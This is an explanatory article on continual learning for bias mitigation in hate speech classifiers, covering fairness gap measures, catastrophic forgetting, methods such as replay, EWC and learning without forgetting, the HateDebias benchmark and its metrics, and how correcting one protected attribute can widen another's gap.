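# Continual learning for bias mitigation when fairness targets change over time

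## What do bias, fairness and forgetting mean for a trained model?

Bias mitigation means changing a machine learning model so that its errors fall more evenly across groups of people. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets while trying to keep what it learned earlier. The two fields overlap when the owner of a deployed model has to correct one bias and later another.

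*HateDebias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, in which a social media platform deploys a hate speech detector and corrects it for racial bias. Later the platform notices a gender bias and has to adapt the same model again without losing what the model already does. The paper calls this setting attribute-incremental, since the task stays the same and only the bias to correct changes.

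The racial bias in the story also occurs in real classifiers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that classifiers trained on Twitter data label tweets in African-American English as abusive more often than tweets in Standard American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, link such bias to human annotators who are insensitive to differences in dialect. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes classifiers that still treat a minority dialect, or just the mention of a protected group, as a sign of a violation.

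The platform could fix this by retraining the model from scratch on all the old and new data, with both corrections in place. Companies often retrain this way even though it takes a lot of computation, according to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) says that retraining large language models from scratch for every addition is prohibitive. The platform may also have deleted the old data, and Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, write that old data can be "unrecorded, proprietary, or simply too cumbersome" to use again.

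Missing labels are a separate obstacle, especially for fairness work, because to correct a racial bias the owner usually needs to know the race of the people behind at least some of the posts. Lin and colleagues could keep only 23,276 of the 59,179 training posts they started with for their benchmark, because the rest lacked demographic information. Such information is also sensitive, and Das, Böse and colleagues argue in *Time to Fake It* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, that this rules out storing and accumulating it. So the owner may have little more than the current model and a new batch of posts with gender labels.

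### Measuring the gap between groups

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, gender or age, that defines the groups to compare when assessing how a model treats people. The bias attribute is the protected attribute that a given training stage is meant to correct for. A group gap is the difference between groups in a chosen rate, and a gap of zero means parity.

Suppose reviewers collect 1,000 harmless posts by Black users and 1,000 by white users. The filter flags 80 of the posts by Black users and 50 by white users. The false positive rates are 8% and 5%, so the false positive gap is 3 percentage points.

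Other rates give other gaps. Write $A$ for the protected attribute (with values 0 and 1), $Y$ for the correct label and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's output. In the filter, $Y=1$ means that a post is hateful and $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the filter flags it. Demographic parity requires the filter to flag the same share of posts in both groups, whatever the posts contain:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

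Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this can rule out even a perfect model. If one group really did post more hate, a filter without a single error would break demographic parity. They propose two measures that take the correct label into account. Equal opportunity compares only the cases where $Y=1$:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

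Equalized odds is stricter, and requires equality for hateful and harmless posts alike:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Worst-group accuracy drops the comparison and reports how well the model does on the group it serves worst:

$$\min_{g} \Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=g)$$

We can see how these differ by adding 200 hateful posts from each group to the example and assuming the filter catches 160 from each group.

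| | Black users | White users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts flagged | 240 of 1,200 (20%) | 210 of 1,200 (17.5%) | 2.5 points |
| Hateful posts flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 3 points |
| Posts judged correctly | 1,080 of 1,200 (90%) | 1,110 of 1,200 (92.5%) | 2.5 points |

This filter satisfies equal opportunity but fails both demographic parity and equalized odds. Its worst-group accuracy is 90% if the groups are Black and white users. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines a group as a combination of attribute and label. That makes four groups here, and the worst-group accuracy is then the 80% on hateful posts.

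Equal opportunity can mislead when applied to a filter. Hardt and colleagues had loans and university admissions in mind, where $Y=1$ is the outcome that people want. In a filter, $Y=1$ marks a hateful post, so the formula compares how much hate the filter catches across groups and ignores the harmless posts it wrongly takes down. Lin and colleagues measure bias by false positive rates, which suits a filter better. This measure also needs care, because the gap would fall to zero if the filter wrongly flagged 30 more posts by white users, which is known as levelling down.

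An attribute such as age has more than two groups, and there are several ways to combine their rates into one number. For demographic parity, Das and colleagues subtract the lowest group's rate from the highest. For equalized odds, they average each group's distance from the overall rates. In the example, the overall false positive rate is 6.5% and each group's rate is 1.5 points away from it, so averaging gives a gap of 1.5 points and subtraction gives 3. Gaps from two papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

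The size of a gap also depends on choices outside the model. A filter normally produces a score, and its owner sets the threshold above which it flags a post. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* that this choice can drastically change the measured bias, and they propose measures that don't need a threshold. One is the probability that a random harmless post from a given group scores lower than a random harmful post from the rest of the data. They group comments by the identity mentioned, while Lin and colleagues group posts by author, so a filter could be fair by one grouping and unfair by the other. The choice of test posts also affects the gap. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), much of the false positive gap in current language models disappears when the test sentences have the same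 wording for every group.

The instruction "remove the racial bias" is therefore too vague to train on or to check later. A fairness target specifies the protected attribute, the measure and the tolerance, for example a false positive gap between Black and white users of at most 2 points. The filter above misses that target but would meet one with a tolerance of 4 points.

### Common ways to reduce a gap

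A correction is a training stage or added component that reduces the group gap for one bias attribute. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which presents a toolkit of debiasing algorithms, sorts them by whether they change the training data, the learning procedure or the predictions.

**Reweighting and resampling** change how much each training example counts. Reweighting gives every combination of group and label its own weight in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Resampling shows the model examples from small groups more often.

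**GroupDRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average over everybody:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $P_g$ is the data of group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The method needs group labels only during training. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no worst group to improve. They therefore combine the method with strong regularization (limits on how closely the model may fit its training data).

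**Adversarial removal** trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the main model's outputs or internal representations, while the main model learns to make that prediction harder. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to make a hate speech classifier rely less on signs of African American English.

**Adjusting outputs** leaves the trained model unchanged. Hardt and colleagues set a different threshold for each group, sometimes with a random element, until the chosen rates match. But the system must know a person's group each time it makes a decision, and a platform may be unable or unwilling to provide this information for race.

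The last method has an advantage when corrections come in sequence because, unlike the training-based methods, it does not change the model's parameters. But if a later stage changes the scores, thresholds that once equalized the groups may no longer do so.

### Why new training undoes old training

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, and uses largely the same ones to process every input. Training on a new task moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the new loss. As van de Ven and colleagues explain, this is likely to push them away from the values that suited the earlier task. Researchers in the 1980s hoped that the effects of these many small changes on older tasks would mostly cancel out. Experiments at the end of that decade instead showed a severe drop in performance on older tasks, which became known as catastrophic forgetting.

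The order of training causes the forgetting, because no term in the loss depends on the first task while the network trains on the second. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn both if their examples alternate during training.

In the case of the filter, let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{race}}$ be the loss for the racial correction and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}$ the loss for the gender correction, each on its own data and each including the ordinary task of recognizing hate speech. Sequential fine-tuning starts from the racially corrected model and minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}(\theta)$ alone. Joint training minimizes

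$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{race}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}(\theta)$$

on all the data at once. Researchers use these two procedures as reference points for every other method. Sequential fine-tuning shows how much a model loses with no protection. Li and Hoiem treat joint training as an upper bound on what their own method can achieve, since it has access to everything. Das and colleagues call the same two baselines "naive sequential" and "accumulated".

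Fairness forgetting occurs when a gap between groups that an earlier stage had reduced grows again. It can happen without any visible loss of accuracy. Suppose that after the racial correction the filter wrongly flags 65 harmless posts from each group, and the gender stage then shifts the numbers back to 80 and 50. The total is still 130 wrong flags, so if nothing else changes, overall accuracy stays the same. An owner who monitors only accuracy will therefore miss the 3-point gap that has returned.

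Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents learning, so the model keeps its gender bias. The literature describes a trade-off between stability, which preserves old abilities, and plasticity, which allows new ones. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) characterizes catastrophic forgetting as high plasticity with little stability. *From Weights to Features* (2026) describes the opposite failure, intransigence, in which constraints meant to protect old tasks leave the model unable to learn new ones. A low forgetting score is therefore not enough, and one also has to check whether the new correction worked.

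### Three basic protections

Replay keeps some earlier examples and mixes them into later training. The loss on these examples joins the loss on the new ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of replay in which each training step draws one small batch from the new data and another of equal size from a memory of earlier examples, then updates the weights on both together. The memory can be very small, so the choice of examples is important. Reservoir sampling, one of the selection rules the paper compares, gives every example seen so far the same chance of being stored. This is a problem for fairness because small groups get few places in the memory. If older users write 5% of the posts, a memory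 with 200 places will hold about ten of their posts, which is not many for preserving an age correction.

Replay also raises the labelling problem. Replaying old posts with their hate labels helps the model keep recognizing hate. The most direct way to also keep the racial correction is to apply its debiasing loss to the replayed posts, which requires the platform to have kept a record of each author's race.

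Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old examples once the earlier stage is over. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the observation that a large network can reach the same performance with many different settings of its weights. There is probably a good solution to the new task close to the old one, and EWC adds a penalty that keeps the search nearby:

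$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

The sum runs over all weights, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier stage, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. $F_i$ is the weight's entry in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the old loss would rise if that weight moved. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for important weights. With $\lambda=1$, moving a weight by 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.2 if $F_i=10$, but only 0.002 if $F_i=0.1$. Training can therefore make most of its changes to weights that matter little to the old task.

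How well this works depends on the importance values, which van de Ven and colleagues consider very hard to estimate correctly. The usual calculation treats every weight as independent of the others. Fairness adds another difficulty, because values calculated from the plain hate speech loss identify the weights that matter for detecting hate, which may not be the ones that keep the racial gap small.

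Learning without forgetting (LwF), the method of Li and Hoiem, protects the model's behaviour instead of its weights. Before the new stage begins, the owner runs the old model on the new data and records its outputs. Training then lowers the new loss while keeping the model's outputs close to the recorded ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \lambda_o \sum_{i} y_i' \log \hat{y}_i'$$

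Here $y_i'$ is the recorded probability of class $i$, $\hat{y}_i'$ is the current one, and $\lambda_o$ sets the weight of the old behaviour. The prime marks a softening step that raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $T=2$, the value Li and Hoiem use, recorded probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely class has more influence on training.

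LwF needs neither old posts nor old demographic labels, which suits the platform well. But it preserves the model's behaviour only on the kinds of input that the new data contain. If the gender dataset has hardly any posts in African-American English, the recorded outputs do little to preserve the earlier correction for racial bias.

A more basic problem is that the task never changes. Li and Hoiem designed LwF for new tasks that have their own output layer, so the old and new targets do not compete for the same output. The filter has only one output, and the recorded values contain the gender bias that the new stage is supposed to remove. A high $\lambda_o$ therefore preserves both the racial correction and the gender bias. One response is to match the old outputs only on selected examples. *BM-CL* (Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues, 2025) does this for the groups that a model already serves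 well and lets its outputs for the other groups change.

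## How is a sequence of bias attributes turned into a learning problem?

The platform in the example corrects its filter for racial bias first and for gender bias later. To compare methods on cases like this, researchers need a definition of what each stage starts with and what it has to achieve. Lin and colleagues offer one, which they call the continuous debiasing task. It has four ingredients:

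- $D_i$ is the dataset for stage $i$.
- $A_i$ is the bias attribute that belongs to that dataset.
- $T_i$ is the stage itself, which takes $D_i$ and $A_i$ and produces an adjusted model.
- $\mathrm{MBias}$ is a function that reports which type of bias a model has.

In the platform's case, $D_1$ contains posts with the race of their authors and $A_1$ is race, while $D_2$ contains newer posts with the authors' gender and $A_2$ is gender. Over $n$ stages, the goal is

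$$\mathrm{MBias}\big(T_i(D_i, A_i)\big) \neq A_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, n$$

The model must be free of racial bias after the racial stage and of gender bias after the gender stage. The attributes can come in any order, but there should be at least three, and the attribute must change from stage to stage.

This formula checks each attribute only once, at the end of its own stage. If the gender stage brings the racial bias back, the model still passes, because the only condition at stage 2 concerns gender. The previous model is not an input to $T_i$, so taken literally, the formula lets the platform train a new model from scratch at every stage. It also sets no tolerance, so it is unclear how small a gap must be before $\mathrm{MBias}$ stops reporting it. In the surrounding text, Lin and colleagues add that the platform must deal with the new bias "without neglecting its original capability",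 and they also want the model to stay accurate.

### A fuller requirement

Let $\theta_0$ be the model before any correction and $\theta_t$ the model after stage $t$. Let $g_i(\theta)$ be the group gap for attribute $A_i$, $\varepsilon_i$ the tolerance for that gap, and $a(\theta)$ the model's accuracy at recognizing hate speech. If the owner accepts an accuracy loss of at most $\delta$, then after every stage $t$ the model must satisfy

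$$g_i(\theta_t) \le \varepsilon_i \;\text{ for all } i \le t, \qquad a(\theta_t) \ge a(\theta_0) - \delta$$

With four attributes, this comes to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 checks on the gaps. Four concern the attribute that was just addressed, and only these appear in the original formula. The other six test whether earlier corrections still hold.

Gaps for attributes later in the sequence are unconstrained. Correcting for race could double the age gap, and the model would still pass its fairness checks until the age stage. An owner who objects to this can limit the gaps for later attributes too.

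Limited access to data makes the problem continual, since joint training could otherwise aim for all of these conditions at once. At stage $t$, the owner has the model $\theta_{t-1}$, the dataset $D_t$ with labels for $A_t$, and perhaps a small memory of older posts. Measuring the racial gap after the gender stage also requires test posts with race labels. Researchers working with a benchmark can keep a test set labeled for every attribute, but a platform that deleted its race labels after stage 1 could not measure the gap.

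### Four things that can change

The bias attribute is only one of the things that can change between stages.

| What changes | Example for the filter | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bias attribute | Correct for race, then for gender | Attribute-incremental |
| Group the data come from | Train on men's posts, then on women's | Domain-incremental |
| Output classes | Separate hateful from harmless posts, then add a class for threats | Class-incremental |
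| Fairness measure or tolerance | Lower the permitted gap from 4 points to 2 | No common name |

In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) define the standard continual learning terms domain-incremental and class-incremental by the mapping $f$ that the model has to learn. Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs within a stage, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of contexts, the different distributions that the data come from over time. In the domain-incremental setting, the mapping is $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$. The possible outputs stay the same, and the model does not need to identify an input's context. In the class-incremental setting, the mapping is $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$, because the model must choose among the classes of all contexts together. They also define a task-incremental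 setting, $f: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$, in which the model is always told which task it is doing.

*Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias* (Churamani, Kara and Gunes, 2021) applies the domain-incremental setting to fairness. The model classifies facial expressions such as happiness and fear. It learns from photos of men and then photos of women, or from photos of one racial group after another, while the list of expressions stays the same.

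Training on one demographic group after another is a different problem from correcting one attribute after another. When men's data comes before women's data, gender is the only protected attribute, and each stage contains only one of its groups. Suppose the model classifies 80% of men's faces correctly after the men's stage, then 70% of men's faces and 82% of women's faces after the women's stage. The 10 points of accuracy it lost on men account for most of the 12-point gap between the groups, so a method that prevents ordinary forgetting would also reduce the gap. When attributes are corrected one after another, every stage contains both men and women, and both older and younger people. The model can then keep its accuracy on all the earlier data and still lose the correction for race.

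The fairness scores differ too. Churamani and colleagues divide the accuracy for the worst-served group by the accuracy for the best-served one, which gives 70/82, or 0.85, in this example. A score of 1 means parity. They present the score as a version of equal opportunity, but it compares overall accuracy rather than true positive rates.

*IncreFA* (2026) addresses a class-incremental problem outside fairness, identifying which image generator produced a picture. Each stage $i$ introduces a set of new generators $\mathcal{Y}_i$ that doesn't overlap with the others, and after stage $t$ the model must choose among all of $\mathcal{Y}_0 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{Y}_t$. The deepfake detectors of Das and colleagues also have to handle a sequence of generators, 11 in total, but they only classify images as real or fake. Their possible outputs therefore stay the same, which makes the setting domain-incremental.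 Van de Ven and colleagues note in their 2024 overview that, in theory, any sequence of tasks can take any of the three standard forms.

The attribute-incremental setting does not fit neatly into any of them. The filter assigns posts to the same two classes at every stage, without information about which bias is being corrected, so the mapping is $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, as in the domain-incremental case. But the fairness term of the loss and the demographic labels it uses change between stages, while the posts can stay the same.

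The fairness target can also change without any new posts, if the measure or tolerance changes. A filter that used to meet its target can fail as soon as a company policy or a law tightens the limit. In the notation above, $\varepsilon_i$ or $g_i$ then depends on $t$. The platform would have to return to an attribute it thought it had finished with, and might no longer have the labels.

In practice, several of these changes may happen at once. *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* (Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024) describes detecting hate speech and similar content as a task that changes with social dynamics, user populations, sources and language. A platform that shifts its focus from racial to gender bias over a year will probably also see changes in its users and their slang.

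### What HateDebias contains

Lin and colleagues took their tweets from the English part of the corpus introduced in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020). That corpus merges several published hate speech datasets and adds each tweet author's age, gender, race and country. The 23,276 training tweets that Lin and colleagues kept may not be a random sample of the English part, because 27% of them are hateful, compared with 37% of the English part as a whole.

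They then randomly divided these tweets into four non-overlapping subsets of 5,819, one each for age, gender, country and ethnicity. They stratified the split so that each combination of hate label and author attributes made up the same proportion of every subset.

| Subset | Older authors | Male authors | Non-US authors | White authors | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2,640 | 2,212 | 1,855 | 1,948 | 1,564 |
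| Gender | 2,639 | 2,213 | 1,854 | 1,948 | 1,561 |
| Country | 2,643 | 2,212 | 1,854 | 1,950 | 1,563 |
| Ethnicity | 2,639 | 2,213 | 1,855 | 1,950 | 1,562 |

None of these counts varies by more than four tweets. The "gender subset" is the one in which the training method has access to the authors' gender but not to the other attributes. Its tweets have no more to do with gender than those in the other three subsets. The experiments cover all 24 possible orders of the four attributes.

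The data distribution therefore stays nearly the same while the fairness target changes. If a racial gap grows again during the gender stage, the cause cannot be a change in the mix of authors or in the share of hateful tweets.

It also makes the benchmark easier than the situation it is meant to represent. In Lin and colleagues' scenario, the platform acts because it sees gender-biased hate speech rising, which would be a change in the posts themselves. The benchmark has no such trend. Every later subset also contains the same mix of authors as the earlier ones, so learning without forgetting always has suitable examples on which to record the old model's outputs.

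### Authors and targets

Huang and colleagues inferred each Twitter user's attributes from their profile instead of asking them. They used Face++, a commercial face analysis service, to estimate age, gender and race from the profile picture, and took the country from the profile's location. They deliberately ignored the text of the tweets, because if race were inferred from a person's writing, any difference in how a classifier treats the groups might only reflect the words used to infer race. The choice affects the results. In their corpus, two common slurs are more typical of white authors, whereas Davidson and colleagues, who inferred race from text, had found the opposite.

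To check Face++, Huang and colleagues showed the profiles of 50 users per language to three annotators each. For English, the majority vote agreed with the software on 86% of ages, 90% of races and 94% of genders. With only 50 people, the figure for age could easily be off by ten points. The annotators also judged by appearance, so they could not catch cases where a photo is misleading or shows somebody else.

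Wrong labels tend to make the measured gap between groups smaller. If 14% of the age labels are wrong at random and the two groups are equally large, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.2, because each labeled group contains some members of the other. Nonrandom errors can distort the gap in either direction, and Huang and colleagues warn that face analysis may make more mistakes for some groups than for others. They still consider the labels useful, since a classifier that treats the labeled groups very differently is biased with respect to some attribute, even if it is not quite the one the labels name.

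The categories are also coarse. Each attribute has two values. The age groups divide at the median, which is 29 for the English users, so the "elder" group includes people in their early thirties. Ethnicity is either white or non-white, so a filter could flag too many harmless posts by Black authors and unusually few by Asian authors and still show no gap between the white and non-white groups.

A larger problem is that the attribute labels describe the people who wrote the tweets, while gender-biased hate speech, the motivating example, would normally mean hate directed at people because of their gender. The paper's sample tweets mix the two. Each is listed with an attribute of its author and a mark for whether it is biased, and the marks seem to depend on what the tweet says about a group. A tweet by an older author about the oldest golf clubs is not marked as biased, but one by an older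 author that calls somebody an old man is. A tweet that mocks Latinos appears as an example of country bias, with "US" as its attribute value. The fairness scores do not use these marks.

There are good reasons to study authors. Huang and colleagues point out that whether a slur is hateful depends partly on who uses it, and the racial bias that Davidson and colleagues found also concerns the treatment of people who post. But a small gender gap on HateDebias only means that the filter wrongly flags men's and women's tweets about equally often. It may still miss much of the hate against women or remove harmless posts that mention them.

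The hate labels also affect the measured bias. Sap and colleagues found that annotators tend to mistake harmless tweets in African-American English for hate. If a tweet is mislabeled this way, flagging it counts as correct and doesn't raise the false positive rate, so the benchmark doesn't measure this part of the racial bias.

### Two scores for a whole sequence

HateDebias uses the "equality difference" of the false positive rate (FPR), for which Huang and colleagues give the formula

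$$g = \sum_{d} \left| \mathrm{FPR}_d - \mathrm{FPR} \right|$$

Here $\mathrm{FPR}_d$ is the false positive rate for group $d$ and $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the overall rate. With two groups, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so the sum equals the gap between them.

The averaged attribute bias (AAB) is the mean of these gaps over all attributes at the end of the sequence:

$$\mathrm{AAB} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\theta_n)$$

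Bias Change (BC) compares each gap at the end with the same gap right after its own correction, leaving out the last attribute, which has had no time to change:

$$\mathrm{BC} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \big( g_i(\theta_n) - g_i(\theta_i) \big)$$

A positive value indicates fairness forgetting, and a negative value means the gaps kept shrinking after the stage that targeted them. Here is an invented sequence of three corrections, with gaps in percentage points and a tolerance of 3 points for each attribute.

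| | Race gap | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| After the race stage | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| After the gender stage | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After the age stage | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The AAB falls from (6 + 5 + 7)/3 = 6 at the start to (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2 at the end. Bias Change is ((4 − 2) + (1 − 3))/2 = 0. The race gap has doubled from 2 to 4 since its correction and now exceeds the limit, but neither measure shows this. The AAB is well within tolerance, and Bias Change indicates no forgetting because the gender gap's fall from 3 to 1 offsets the rise in the race gap. The sequence passes the original formula, because every gap was within tolerance at the end of its own stage, but it fails one of the six checks in the fuller requirement.

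Bias Change can also look better when a correction is weak. If the race stage had reduced the gap only to 5 points and the final value were still 4, the race term would be −1 instead of +2, although the final model would be no fairer. The score should therefore be reported with the AAB, and preferably with the whole table of gaps.

AAB and Bias Change don't measure how much hate the filter misses. A filter that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero for every group, so it scores zero on both. It would still be 73% accurate on the training tweets, because 73% of them are harmless. Lin and colleagues also report the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives both classes equal weight. This score would be low for such a filter because it catches no hateful tweets.

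### Where the stage boundaries come from

These definitions assume that somebody has already divided the training into stages. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat this division as a separate choice. It distinguishes the data stream, the "task cut" that divides it, and the model that learns from it. Forgetting scores compare performance at the boundaries between stages, so they depend on the cut even when the model does not.

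For example, suppose the owner in the invented table ran the gender and age corrections back to back and recorded them as one stage. The final model would be identical, but race would now be the only attribute from an earlier stage, and Bias Change would be 4 − 2 = 2 points instead of 0.

How the data is divided into tasks can also change which method looks best. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) divided the same network traffic data into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, keeping the model and training budget fixed. With 9-day tasks, sequential fine-tuning had a forgetting score of 0.08 and replay a slightly worse 0.20. With 44-day tasks, the scores were 5.71 and 2.15, so replay looked far better. The sizes of the scores are not strictly comparable across the three divisions, because Filat and colleagues rescaled the data separately within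 each task. The study also covers only traffic forecasting, so it doesn't show how much the division into tasks would change scores on a fairness benchmark.

Korte and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which a small network learned to imitate a second network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. With total training held constant, dividing the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks changed which parts of it the first network retained. Training on the tasks in the opposite order reversed this pattern.

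In HateDebias, a boundary is the point where the training method loses access to one attribute and gains access to another. The boundaries do not come from the data, since the subsets are random samples with no order in time. Korte and colleagues separate stages that bring new data from stages that bring a new objective, and they classify a new objective as a change in the learner. The stages of HateDebias are almost entirely of the second kind, so methods developed for changing data may be protecting the model against the wrong kind of change.

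Bias corrections have more natural boundaries than network traffic, which has no obvious point at which one task ends and the next begins. A platform decides on a certain day to correct for gender bias, perhaps after an audit or a complaint. The tidy stages in HateDebias are harder to defend, because each attribute gets 5,819 fully labelled tweets and exactly one turn, and the next correction follows immediately. A real platform might have a few hundred posts with gender labels and months of ordinary updates between corrections, and it might have to return to race when the way people write changes.

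## Does correcting one bias make others worse?

Correcting bias for one attribute can change the gaps for others, even without later training. These side effects can be harmful or helpful. Most experiments on them use tables of personal records or general-purpose language models, not hate speech filters. They also test each correction in isolation, so they provide no direct evidence about sequences of corrections.

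Correcting one bias can make another worse through arithmetic alone. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview from 100 equally qualified applicants. The model selects 8 of the 10 white men, 18 of the 40 Black men, 18 of the 40 white women and 1 of the 10 Black women. That is 26 of the 50 men (52%) and 19 of the 50 women (38%), a gender gap of 14 percentage points. The race gap is also 14 points, because the model selects 26 of the 50 white applicants and 19 of the 50 Black applicants.

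The employer first corrects for gender by adding seven interviews, which all go to white women, and then corrects for race by adding 14 for Black men.

| | White men (of 10) | Black men (of 40) | White women (of 40) | Black women (of 10) | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 8 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 14 points | 14 points |
| After the gender correction | 8 | 18 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 28 points |
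| After the race correction | 8 | 32 | 25 | 1 | 28 points | 0 |
| Equal rates in all four groups | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The gender correction works, but it doubles the race gap. The race correction then brings back a gender gap twice as large as the original. The employer now interviews 66 people instead of 45, and still only one is a Black woman.

The two targets are compatible, as the last row shows. If the model selects half of each group, it also selects half of all men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. Any other common rate works too. At 80%, the employer would interview 8, 32, 32 and 8 people from the four groups, and nobody from the original selection would lose a place.

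### Who receives the extra places

The side effect of the gender correction depends on which women get the seven places. If $x$ of them go to white women and the rest to Black women, the new race gap in percentage points is

$$14 + 2x - 2(7 - x) = 4x$$

The gap is 28 points when $x=7$, as in the table, and zero when $x=0$. Giving seven places to Black women would therefore close both gaps at once.

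A correction that ignores race might give the seven places to white and Black women in proportion to their numbers. Since 80% of the women are white, $x$ would then be 5.6 on average and the race gap would rise to 22.4 points. The gap rises because sex and race are correlated in this population. The phi coefficient $\phi$, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no attributes on a scale from −1 to 1, is −0.6 here for being male and being white. In a population that is half male and half white, spreading seven places proportionally among women changes the race gap by $-14\phi$ points, which is a rise of 8.4 points in this example. If most of the women were Black and $\phi$ were +0.6, the race gap would fall by 8.4 points instead.

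In practice, bias corrections don't spread favourable decisions evenly. Reject option classification, for example, changes only decisions where a person's score is close to the threshold. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* how using it to correct gender bias can widen the race gap. Non-white men and white women each belong to one favoured and one disfavoured group, so their scores tend to lie near the threshold. The correction then takes favourable decisions from non-white men and gives them to white women.

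When the number of places is fixed, the losses matter as much as the gains. Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) simulated quotas on existing datasets in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*. One dataset contained the hourly wages of 5,779 City of Chicago employees, among whom men were more likely than women to have full-time jobs. A quota for women among the highest-paid positions made men who worked part-time even more underrepresented. Smirnov and colleagues call this a "debiasing paradox", because a correction that helps a group on average can hurt people who were already badly off for a reason the correction ignores.

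### How often it happens with tabular data

Chen and colleagues tested how common harmful side effects are. They used five standard datasets, which cover income, reoffending, credit card default and, in two cases, medical care. Each dataset has two protected attributes, which are sex and age for the credit data and sex and race for the others. They applied 11 debiasing methods to one attribute at a time and measured how fairness changed for the other. Five datasets with two attributes each, four types of model and three fairness measures gave 120 scenarios per method. They ran each experiment 20 times and compared the averages.

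The untargeted gap grew in 57.5% of scenarios on average, but the methods differed widely.

| Method | How it works | Untargeted gap grew | Grew with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic training examples to balance groups | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Changes decisions near the threshold | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial removal | Makes the attribute hard to predict from the model | 64.2% | 40.0% |
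| Reweighting | Changes how much each training example counts | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Equalized odds processing | Adjusts outputs separately for each group | 22.5% | 3.3% |

A method with no systematic side effect would still widen the other gap by chance in roughly half of all scenarios, so the average of 57.5% overstates how often mitigation has a systematic side effect. The share of scenarios with a statistically significant and large effect is more informative, and it averaged 29.1%. But "large" refers to consistency across the repeated runs, so a gap that grew by one point in nearly every run could count as a large effect.

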